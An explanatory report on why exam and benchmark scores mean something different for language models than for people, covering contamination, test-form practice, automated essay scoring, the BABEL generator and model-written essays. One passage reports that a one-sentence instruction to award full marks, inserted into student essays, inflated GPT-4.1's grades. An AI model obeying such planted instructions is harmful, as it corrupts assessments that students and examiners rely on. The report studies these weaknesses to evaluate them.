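# Formulaic competence and real ability in language models: what essays and exam scores show

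## Why an exam score means one thing for a person and another for a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A user types a question, and the model continues the text with an answer. Researchers and companies judge these systems largely by giving them tests, many of which were first written as exams for people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise. A person with that score can almost certainly read a contract and explain it to a client, even though the exam tests only part of that ability. Drawing the same conclusion about a language model requires a separate argument.

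Some of what a model produces shows formulaic competence, which is the ability to reliably produce output in a familiar form, such as an essay, a textbook solution or an exam answer, by whatever means. Transferable skill is ability that still works when the wording, format, rules or setting differ from those in training. In this report, "real ability" means transferable skill. This definition leaves open whether a model with real ability also understands anything.

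### How a model learns from text

Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. They feed it the beginning of a text, such as "The capital of France is", and let it guess the next word. The first guess might be "toaster". They then adjust the parameters so that "Paris" becomes a little more likely, and repeat this trillions of times with other texts. Formally, training lowers a quantity called the loss:

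loss = −Σ log p(next word | the words before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next (in practice, often a piece of a word). The formula has no term for truth or importance. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text.

In a 2023 blog post, *Process vs. Product*, the software engineer Steve Newman drew two consequences from this procedure. The first is that the loss treats a harmless rewording and a factual error alike. Suppose the training text is "The capital of France is Paris." One model leans toward "The capital city of France is Paris" and another toward "The capital of France is Rome", so each misses by one word. If a model gives the word in the text a probability of 0.7, its loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, whether the other 0.3 went to the rewording or to the wrong city. Second, Newman inferred that much of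 training goes into matching style, which would help explain why the models of the time were so much better at style than at thought. This inference probably goes a bit too far. Writers vary in their wording but agree about the capital of France, so a model can get its loss close to zero on the fact but not on the phrasing. Training therefore does teach the fact, even though no single step penalises a factual error more than a rewording.

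Newman's other point was that training text includes finished novels and working code but very little of the drafting and debugging behind them. Schoolchildren learn long multiplication by practising a procedure, rather than by inferring it from a list of correct answers. GPT-4, trained mostly on the answers, failed to multiply 3523 by 5573 in all ten of Newman's attempts, though he granted that the way models split numbers into pieces also hurt its performance. He thought the remedy was to train models on the process itself, and he doubted that having them work through a task step by step would solve the problem. Models have since been trained on reasoning steps, which changes his premise that they learn mostly from finished work.

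That training happens later, in post-training, when developers work on the finished base model. They show it questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer a question instead of writing more like it. They also build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a fixed layout. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), R1-Zero began to reflect on its own work and try other approaches during that training, without worked examples to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that improvements increasingly come from post-training. Arguments based on what next-word prediction cannot teach therefore apply mostly to models from 2023. But post-training also lets developers train a model for a particular kind of test.

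### What an exam takes for granted

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure. Nobody can observe "mathematical reasoning" directly, so a test relies on a proxy, a measurable feature used in its place. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the ability itself. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of a puzzle site that tells players they are smarter than 95% of CEOs because they finished a puzzle faster. Even perfectly accurate timing would be a poor guide to who is smarter.

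In AI research the test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the right number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 38% drew on human exams or other existing material, and that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

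Exam questions are a rather thin proxy for ability, but they work for people because examiners can rely on several facts about the candidates. One is that the candidates have not seen the questions. Examiners keep the paper secret until the day, but a model trains on a large part of the public web, including old exam papers. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: files copied from the benchmark's own repository, blog posts and teaching materials that restate the questions, question-and-answer sets used in post-training, and deliberate inclusion. An early sign of contamination came from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent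 ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed this result in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2023.

Exams are also designed for people, whose memory is limited. *Skill-Mix* (2023) points out that the difficulty of human exams depends on a time limit and closed books, and that models train on the textbooks. For a student, learning the method is much less work than memorising ten thousand solved problems, so a correct answer is decent evidence that the student knows the method. For a model, that difference in work is much smaller or absent.

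People's scores on very different mental tests correlate, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). This is why an employer can infer more from an exam score than the exam covers. The pattern is stronger in language models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Krakauer found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks. When he split the models by release date and used four benchmarks, the share peaked at 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024 and fell to 64% once reasoning models arrived, though the 64% figure rests on four models.

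A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, which is evidence for taking scores seriously. That evidence is limited, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which raises all the correlations. Every test in these batteries is also a benchmark, so a general knack for benchmarks would produce the same pattern as a general ability. Outside the batteries, models can have an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international report, describes models that excel in complex contexts but fail at counting objects. Some differences between people and models favour the models. On *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, people's scores fell from 87% on relations (which object is closer) to 71% on thresholds (how many objects are near), while those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell less, from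 94% to 86%. This comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

Finally, an exam tests only a sample of the skills it is meant to measure, and that sample only needs to be good enough for judging people. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that results on such problems would not predict performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle. The size of the numbers hardly matters for a student, since anyone who can solve the problem can also use a calculator.

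Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has a general condition that covers all of these cases, called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write a test-taker's score on question i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait, αᵢ is a baseline for the question, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Equal scores point to equal traits only if α and λ are the same for both groups of test-takers. A leaked question raises α for the model that has seen it. A question that people must reason out and a model can look up, so to speak, has a different λ. Their comparison is with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm: it may well display a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died.

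They conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. That conclusion seems stronger than their argument supports. Without invariance, nobody can infer a human trait from a model's score, but a human exam may still predict how a model will do on other tasks, provided someone checks that it does.

### Leaked questions, familiar forms and narrow exams

A score can overstate ability because the model memorised the questions, because it memorised the form of the test, or because the exam is narrower than the work. The first of these is simple enough to write down. Let c be the share of test questions that leaked into training, r the model's accuracy on those, and a its accuracy on new questions of the same kind. Then

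observed score = c·r + (1 − c)·a

With c = 0.3, r = 0.95 and a = 0.6, the score is 0.285 + 0.42 = 0.705, or 70.5% for a model whose ability is 60%. The inflation equals c·(r − a), so it shrinks as the model improves. With a = 0.9, the same leak adds only 1.5 points. A model can therefore have high ability even when contamination is heavy, and proof of a leak does not by itself show how much the leak raised the score.

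Recent measurements of c vary widely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by letting each one keep writing after it had answered a question. Some reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the answers. This exposed 80.1% of the GSM8K test set for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The study then recomputed every score with leaked questions marked wrong, and ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%.

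That drop overstates the leak's effect, because marking leaked questions wrong amounts to setting r to zero. In the worked example, this would give 42% instead of the true 60%. Dividing ERNIE's 17.2% by the 19.9% of questions that showed no leak gives a better estimate of a, about 86%. By this estimate, the leak added roughly five points. The 86% is probably somewhat too high, because the study counted only verbatim reproductions and some of the remaining questions may have leaked in other forms.

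An experiment in *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) also measured the gap between r and a directly. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each of which depended on a private fact that nobody could deduce from the task. He trained two versions of each model, so that one had seen a given fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points over a guessing rate of about 25%, so a model that has seen the answer evidently does not always produce it. When Singh restructured the tasks, 2.8 to 5.6 points of the gain remained, so altering a question does not always remove the benefit of a leak.

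Rankings are more reliable than scores. If c and r are about the same for every model, the formula still ranks the model with the higher a first. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997. However, their models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and they would expect the order to change when leak rates are as unequal as 80% and 0.8%.

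A model can also learn the form of a test without training on any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, holding the amount of training computation fixed. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same practice on similar questions, and the lead disappeared. The newer models had led because of practice, and the older ones had apparently been capable of more than their scores showed.

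In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report a case closer to learning only a test's form. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by as much on the half the model had never seen. Accuracy did not change on a related test of detective puzzles, but the model was near chance on that test to begin with, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement.

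Harder variants of exam problems can reveal differences in skill that the standard versions hide. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard engineering problems, which made them look nearly equal. On 25 harder problems, each spanning more than one physical regime, seven of 14 models solved 22 or more, a middle group solved 13 to 19, and two solved none. The best model solved all 25, while the middle group's errors were mostly recognisable textbook shortcuts. A high score on the standard set was therefore compatible with transferable skill or with much less of it.

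New questions and formats don't help when the exam leaves out part of the work. Correcting for leaks recovers only a, the formula's term for accuracy on new exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble what lawyers do all day. They added that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little on practical skills that are hard to test in a standard way. Giving a model the work itself would test its ability directly, but fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

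## The five-paragraph essay as a test of writing, and how it was gamed before language models

American schools teach a standard form for short essays, and many state writing tests have rewarded it. The five-paragraph essay opens with an introduction that leads to a thesis, a sentence giving the writer's position and three reasons for it. Each of the next three paragraphs takes up one reason, starting with a topic sentence and going on to details. The conclusion restates the thesis and the reasons. For the question "Should schools require uniforms?", an outline might look like this:

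1. Introduction: people have long argued about school dress. Thesis: schools should require uniforms because they save money, prevent teasing and make mornings easier.
2. Uniforms save money. Details and an example.
3. Uniforms prevent teasing. Details and an example.
4. Uniforms make mornings easier. Details and an example.
5. Conclusion: for these three reasons, schools should require uniforms.

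A student can fill in this outline while knowing almost nothing about uniforms, and could argue the opposite just as easily. Some teachers prescribe the form down to the sentence. ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* describes a version with a three-sentence introduction and exactly one compound sentence in the discussion part of each body paragraph. Nobody seems sure where the form came from, though some scholars trace it to classical rhetoric, according to Sawchuk (2016), in *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay History?*

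### Why testing bodies favour the form

The first large-scale writing tests consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions about grammar and style. Critics objected that these did not measure writing, so testing companies began having graders read whole essays. Bruce Bowles, an English professor, tells this history in *The Five-Paragraph Theme Teaches "Beyond the Test"*, a chapter in *Bad Ideas About Writing*. Grading essays improved construct validity, but graders disagree with one another. Education Week (1995) reported that two graders' scores correlate at only about 0.50 to 0.60. At a correlation of 0.55, one grader's scores account for about 30% of the variance in the other's.

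A fixed form helps graders agree because they can learn to check for a thesis with three points, topic sentences and a conclusion that restates the argument. Bowles gives 80% agreement as the usual target, and every disagreement costs a testing company money because someone has to resolve it.

Even so, a written test asks more of students than the multiple-choice test it replaces. When California made this change, an official quoted in *Schools Stress Writing for the Test* (Manzo, 2001) said it would force schools to teach writing to struggling students they had neglected. At one California school that usually did well, nearly all the students failed to reach proficiency on the new test. They may have been weaker writers than their teachers believed, or lacked practice in the kinds of essay on the test.

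### The case against the form and the case for it

George Hillocks, an English professor at the University of Chicago, led a study of writing tests in five states that involved more than 350 teachers, administrators and officials. In *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (2003), he reports that nearly 55% of those interviewed in Texas and 72% in Illinois concentrated on formulaic writing, mainly the five-paragraph essay. In contrast, 6% of teachers spoke of teaching a formula in Kentucky, where students submitted a portfolio written over a year or more, and 5% did in New York, where the test supplied texts to write about. The gap is very large, though the states differ in more than their tests.

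The Texas and Illinois tests gave students an issue to write about but no information on it. One Texas question was whether teenagers should have to do a year of unpaid community service after high school. The state's scoring guide included a model of a "fully elaborated" reason against the idea, in which a student explains that he has to pay $350 a month for his Nissan 280 ZX and its insurance. Hillocks counted five supporting claims in the passage, only one of which had evidence. He thought teachers learned from the guide that evidence was unnecessary and that adding more text would raise the score.

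John Warner, who has taught writing at four colleges, thinks the rules do harm even apart from the tests. Writers have to choose a structure that suits their audience and purpose, and students who follow a rule about where the thesis goes don't practice making that choice. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Warner called the resulting essays "writing-related simulations", which pass a superficial check without making students better at argument.

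Teachers who use the form mostly defend it as a scaffold. One New York teacher told Sawchuk that a freer workshop method had fallen short for students with disabilities or weak spelling and grammar, and that the fixed structure helped them state their ideas clearly. A Connecticut teacher used the form in middle school but made older students throw out any college application essay that followed it. Warner anticipates this defence in his 2018 book *Why They Can't Write*, where he compares the form to training wheels, which let a child think he is learning to ride when he isn't. Steve Graham, who has studied writing instruction for more than 30 years, told Sawchuk that little research compares the form with other ways of teaching, so neither side has much evidence.

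Thomas Basbøll, a writing instructor, goes further and defends the form as a test. In *How They Must Write*, an early 2023 post on his blog Inframethodology, he lays out an essay of thirty sentences:

(2 + 2 + 2) + 3 × (1 + 5) + (1 + 3 + 2) = 30

The introduction has two sentences on the state of the world, two on the state of the field and two on the essay itself. Each body paragraph has a key sentence and five supporting sentences. The last paragraph states the conclusion in one sentence, restates the main points in three and returns to the world or the field in two. Basbøll argues that anyone who claims academic knowledge of a subject should be able to write such an essay about it. We don't think less of an eight-year-old's sums because a calculator can do them, and he would give the same respect to an eighteen-year-old's thirty coherent sentences on Hamlet and his mother.

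He would have students write for up to three hours, without the internet, on a question they have not seen about material they have studied. A grader who knows *Hamlet* can tell whether the student has read it, whereas on the Texas test nobody could check much in an essay about a community service scheme that did not exist. So Hillocks's complaint and Basbøll's defence are compatible, at least as far as testing goes.

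### How a computer came to grade essays

If trained graders look for features of form, a computer might do so more cheaply. Ellis Page, of the University of Connecticut, began work on this in 1964. In 1966 he coined "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a grader cares about, such as apt choice of words, and "prox" for an approximation that a computer can measure, such as the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones. The terms correspond to construct and proxy.

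*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes the first trial. At least four teachers graded each of 272 high school essays, typists punched the texts onto cards, and a program measured 30 features, which Page called proxes. Variation in word length correlated with the teachers' grades at 0.53, average word length at 0.51, essay length at 0.32 and the number of paragraphs at 0.06. Page chose weights for the proxes that best predicted the grades, and the weighted sum correlated with the grades at 0.71. He then fitted weights on one half of the essays and tested them on the other half. He printed the correlations among four teachers and the computer, labelled only A to E, and asked readers which one was the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and readers could not identify the computer from the table.

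On a further set of 256 essays, the program predicted teachers' ratings of creativity (0.71) about as well as their ratings of ideas (0.72) or mechanics (0.69), although critics had expected it to fail on creativity. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored the order of words. Shuffling the sentences of a good essay would have left nearly all of the 30 measurements unchanged. The program worked because students who had better ideas also tended to use longer words.

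The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE for applicants to graduate school, has used a grading program called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, give its method, which amounts to

score = a + b · Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the essay's value on feature i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that feature across essays, and wᵢ is its weight. The constants a and b give the scores the same average and spread as a human grader's. Of the ten features in version 2, four were rates of error or poor style, two concerned rare and long words, and two compared the essay's vocabulary with that of graded essays on the same question.

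The remaining two, organization and development, generally carried the most weight. For organization, the program labelled parts of the text as thesis, main point, support or conclusion, and measured how far the essay fell short of a minimum five-paragraph essay. A fourth main point earned nothing extra. Development was the average length of the labelled parts. The vocabulary comparison, which came closest to checking content, averaged about 15% of the weight. The score did not depend on whether the essay's claims were true.

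ETS had evidence that these scores were meaningful. Among nearly 2,000 students who had each written two essays, e-rater's scores on the two correlated at 0.59, about the same as the correlation for the average of two human graders' scores (0.58). But consistent scores are not necessarily valid, since a student who writes long essays probably does so every time. Attali and Burstein note that a program that scored only length would agree with human graders almost as well as they agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid. They cite one earlier study in which e-rater's scores matched students' writing outside the test somewhat less well than human scores did, and another in which a rival program matched it about as well as human graders did.

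### The BABEL experiment

All of this evidence came from students who were trying to write well. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, wanted to know what would happen if an essay had the proxies but no meaning. He compares a proxy to a wall of books, which usually indicates a well-read owner, although an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

In 2014 Les Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weeks, meeting once a week. The program takes one to three keywords and produces an essay of about 500 words that is mostly grammatical but makes no sense. One essay contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." BABEL's essays got high scores from all four grading programs the group could access, including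 e-rater.

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes the e-rater trial. ETS sold access to a practice website that graded the two GRE essays by machine, one arguing a position and the other analysing someone else's argument. The site accepted up to 1,000 words, so for longer submissions Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together at random. He submitted 38 essays in 19 pairs. On a scale of 1 to 6, all scored between 4 and 6, and 16 received a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. An advocate of automated grading had earlier run the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, and it received only 2s and 3s.

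Perelman says that e-rater measured organization and development just by counting paragraphs and measuring their length. That is a little unfair, since the published design is meant to identify theses and main points. But e-rater evidently could not distinguish a thesis from a sentence that only sounded like one, and it gave no weight to the order of paragraphs.

On the real GRE, a trained person also grades every essay, and if the two scores disagree, a second person replaces the machine, so a BABEL essay would fail. The experiment shows that an essay needs no meaning to get a high e-rater score, but not that people with high scores write badly. Most people who can type 950 grammatical words in half an hour can probably write a decent essay.

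In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor took up the challenge by producing 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 real exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. The researchers trained a detector on e-rater's own features, and it separated BABEL essays from students' essays without error in 41,260 cases. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100, and human graders had given all but one of those a 1 or marked them unscorable.

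The detector was this accurate because BABEL's vocabulary was so extreme that its values on the feature for sophisticated vocabulary did not overlap with students' at all. A scoring formula that adds up weighted features counts such a value as very good writing, while a detector can use it as a sign that no student wrote the essay. Neither needs to measure whether the sentences make sense. Cahill and colleagues also tried a measure closer to meaning, the average relatedness of all the words in an essay. BABEL scored lower than students on every task, but the ranges overlapped considerably on essays that summarised and compared two sources.

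Perelman answered that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can memorise long words and pad their sentences, however, and the detector would almost certainly miss that. The underlying scores also remained high, with the 2016 version of e-rater giving a 5 to about three-quarters of the BABEL essays for a teachers' exam and to nearly all of those comparing two sources in a test of English. Cahill and colleagues agreed that the new scores were much higher than the essays deserved.

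It is less clear how much ordinary students gain from such tricks. In one ETS experiment, replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of scores unchanged. Coaching may raise scores more. On the GRE essay that argues a position, e-rater scored test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. ETS researchers suggested that some of these test-takers had memorised long passages at coaching schools, and that e-rater did not detect that the passages were slightly off topic, although human graders noticed.

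Instructions can give human graders similar blind spots. According to Bowles, Perelman also coached students for essay tests with human graders, telling them to write more, use big words and add details whether or not they were true. One student wrote that American competition with Communist Russia caused the Great Depression. The graders had been trained to disregard factual errors.

### Low-order correlations and inattentive readers

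The economist Robin Hanson thinks many students write roughly as BABEL does, only better. In *Better Babblers*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes writing as knowledge of which words go together. A writer can know which words are common, which word tends to follow another, which tends to follow a given pair, and so on for longer sequences. Larger units also have patterns, such as the kind of sentence that usually follows a topic sentence. Anyone can learn the simple patterns, called low-order correlations, from enough examples. An expert's writing also depends on what Hanson calls deep structure, such as a theory of how prices form, which simple patterns capture badly.

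After eighteen years of grading, Hanson concluded that the median student learns mostly low-order correlations, such as which terms belong to a subject and which of them sound good together. When the right answer differs from the one these correlations suggest, most of these students get it wrong. He called this kind of talk "babbling" and predicted that machines would get better at imitating weak student essays.

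Suppose an economics exam contains the question "A bakery's rent goes up. Should it charge more for bread?" The words "cost" and "price" go together, so the easy answer is yes. In the textbook model, the bakery's profit is

profit = (p − c) · q(p) − F

where p is the price of a loaf, c the cost of making one, q(p) the number sold at that price and F the rent. The rent does not depend on p, so the price that gave the highest profit before still does, and the answer is no. An essay question such as "Discuss how costs affect prices" would let both kinds of student write much the same thing.

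Suppose half the class understands the theory. If 90% of those who understand it and 90% of those who don't can answer a question, the chance that a student who answers correctly understands the theory stays at 50%. If 80% of those who understand get the bakery question right and only 10% of the others do, a correct answer raises that chance to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. The question has to be new, though, because if it came up every year, students could memorise "rent doesn't affect the price".

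Sarah Constantin extended the argument to readers in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). OpenAI had just released samples from GPT-2, an early predecessor of GPT-4. They looked like ordinary news stories, fantasy fiction and homework when Constantin skimmed them, but when she concentrated she noticed contradictions, such as unicorns that had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and a morning mist that cleared as day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. She also thought that machine learning generally couldn't do explicit reasoning, which was a fair description of GPT-2 but doesn't fit today's reasoning models.

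Constantin had noticed something similar in job interviews, where every applicant seemed bright but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem. Several commenters on her post said they could usually tell in conversation how clever someone was. She suggested that they might be asking probing questions, which she avoided when trying to be friendly. If so, the applicants seemed bright in conversation partly because it did not test them.

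Hanson's claim is about the writers, and the evidence for it is weak. He gives no counts, and students may fail a question simply because it is hard. One of Constantin's commenters argued that people do have deep structure for everyday matters and "wing it" in technical subjects because learning them properly takes too much effort. Constantin's evidence about readers is also anecdotal, but anyone can repeat her check on the GPT-2 samples.

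Much of what both of them describe may come from the task. Hillocks asks his readers whether they could write a convincing case for or against compulsory community service in 40 minutes. He expects that most could not, because they would have no facts to use. An essay on that question, whether empty or fluent, is therefore weak evidence of how well its writer can think.

He advised a high school near Chicago that tried a different test. Students received a fictional school's security policy, five years of figures on theft, vandalism and other offences, enrolment figures, and statements from people involved. They had one class period to read and a second to write. One student pointed out that cases of battery had risen from 40 to 107 while the school had grown by only about 150 students a year, and concluded that crime was outpacing enrolment. A grader could check this claim against the tables.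 After a year that included five or six weeks of lessons on argument, scores rose by more than 1.2 standard deviations. However, the scoring guide gave credit for evidence, warrants and rebuttals, which the lessons had taught, so some of the gain may have come from learning a new form.

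## Essays written by language models and what graders reward

Essays by language models make sense, unlike BABEL's, which still got high scores from grading programs. Some human graders prefer language models' essays to students' work. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, cite an early example, a 2023 study by Herbold and colleagues in which teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays in English above those of non-native students. Park and Han analyzed one such result to find out what the extra points were for.

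### Where a model's extra points came from

The essays came from an existing collection of Korean argumentative writing. Students had written six of them, two each in elementary, middle and high school. The other 24 came from four models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1), with instructions to write at one of those three levels. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The students' essays averaged 53.44 and the models' 71.79, a gap of 18.35 points. For each criterion j, Park and Han computed

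Δⱼ = models' average on j − students' average on j

and the 16 differences add up to the gap. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Criteria | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.3 | 10.0 | +4.7 |
| Register (formal enough for an argument) | 5 | 1.4 | 4.9 | +3.5 |
| Thesis, evidence and counterargument (six criteria) | 30 | 15.7 | 24.8 | +9.1 |
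| Organization (two) | 10 | 5.4 | 9.1 | +3.6 |
| Word choice and sentence construction (three) | 20 | 15.9 | 18.3 | +2.4 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.9 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| Creativity of content and of wording (two) | 20 | 5.8 | 2.0 | −3.8 |
| Total | 100 | 53.4 | 71.8 | +18.3 |

Spelling and register together account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. The models got the maximum for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70 of 72. The spelling scale gave an essay all ten points if fewer than 1% of its words had errors and none if 3% or more did, so a student who made 15 mistakes in 500 words lost all ten.

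Without the two criteria related to spelling, the models would still lead by about ten points. The largest block in the table covers thesis, evidence and counterargument, the parts of the rubric that come closest to argument. For depth of evidence, students averaged 1.61 out of 5 and models 3.39. The rubric covers whether evidence is appropriate, sufficient and detailed, but not whether it is true, so this lead may be less meaningful than it looks.

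Students' essays averaged highest on creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with Qwen2's on creative wording. Creative content was a yes-or-no judgment worth ten points. Readers said yes in 8 of 18 ratings of students' essays, 5 of 18 for Qwen2 and 1 of 18 for GPT-4o.

These were also the criteria on which the readers agreed least. Park and Han measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when readers give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have nothing in common. For the three readers' average, it was 0.82 on the total, 0.41 on creative content, 0.36 on creative wording and 0.23 on phrasing. One reader thought every model's Korean was more natural than the students', while another gave the students 4.17 out of 5 for phrasing and no model more than 0.83. The students' lead on these criteria could easily disappear with three different readers. A testing body that wants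 its graders to agree also has a reason to give such criteria little weight, which helps whoever does well on the others.

Six essays are too few to represent Korean students in general, and the models date from about 2024. The readers had helped build the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay while scoring it. Their opinion of AI writing may therefore have affected the scores in either direction. Half the rubric's points are for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework it adapts. This weighting makes little difference, since the models stay well ahead when all 16 criteria count equally. The students' ages matter more. Their average score rose from 42.5 in elementary school to 64.0 in high school, and the models' lead fell from 24.75 points to 8.63.

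Graders can agree on more than spelling if the questions are specific enough. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAYBENCH*, argue that broad criteria such as fluency and coherence hide models' weaknesses because models score high on them. For each of four kinds of Chinese essay, they wrote detailed questions at several levels, from basic to advanced, and gave each level three times the weight of the one below. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used this scheme to score essays by seven models, its rankings correlated with those of human annotators at 0.82, compared with 0.75 for a more general scheme. Three annotators judged each pair of essays, and all three gave the same verdict 58% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if they had chosen randomly among "A", "B" and "tie".

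### GPT-4.1 grades GPT-4.1

Estonian students finish school with a national essay exam. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether models could help grade it, but in one experiment GPT-4.1 wrote the essays. The model received the students' instructions for a 400-word essay, two source texts on free speech and hate speech, and the grading rubric rewritten as advice. Of its 20 essays, 19 got the maximum of 27 points and one got 26. Of 764 student essays from a 2024 trial exam, one human grader had given full marks to seven and the other to two, with no essay getting full marks from both.

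However, the grader of the 20 essays was GPT-4.1 itself. The human graders' average for the students was 13.95, which makes the model's lead look like 13 points:

26.95 − 13.95 = 13.00

GPT-4.1 gave the same students an average of 18.2, even with a prompt that told it not to be lenient. Against its own standard the lead is

26.95 − 18.20 = 8.75

so about a third of the apparent lead comes from a more generous grader. The remaining 8.75 points are still a lot on a 27-point scale, but they may include some favouritism. GPT-4.1 decided what "clear argument" meant when it wrote the essays and again when it graded them. No human grader saw the 20 essays, so nobody knows what they would have scored in the real exam.

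GPT-4.1 was also easy to manipulate as a grader. When Karjus and colleagues inserted a one-sentence order to give full marks into 100 ninth-grade essays, it scored the essays an average of 6.43 points higher.

The students also had a harder task because they wrote under time pressure. Because the trial exam didn't count, a few handed in a poem or just a title. Karjus and colleagues conclude that the rubric describes features of a finished text that a model can reliably optimise. They would now treat the score as a measure of performance on a narrow, timed task rather than as a proxy for general writing ability.

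Human readers making real decisions have been harder to please. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. According to a commercial detector, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was mostly AI-written, although the program forbade it. After ChatGPT's release, the essays improved a great deal in grammar, style and clarity, but less in voice, in answering the question and in showing leadership or commitment to public service. This resembles the Korean pattern, in a sample more than two hundred times as large.

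Even so, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants. Among applicants whose essays were also of similar quality, the difference was 2.6 points. In an experiment, admissions officers recognised AI writing better than chance but far from perfectly. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and whether a model wrote them. The officers were probably penalising suspected rule-breaking, at least in part, so the lower ratings are weak evidence of how well the models wrote.

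### What shows only across many essays

A grader who reads one essay cannot know that the model would make the same points in the next hundred. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, compared 1,375 essays by American middle and high school students with 1,000 by models, all on either car-free cities or the Electoral College. A model extracted the claims from each essay, and a program turned each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The rarity of a claim is then

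rarity = 1 − average similarity to the five most similar claims in the collection

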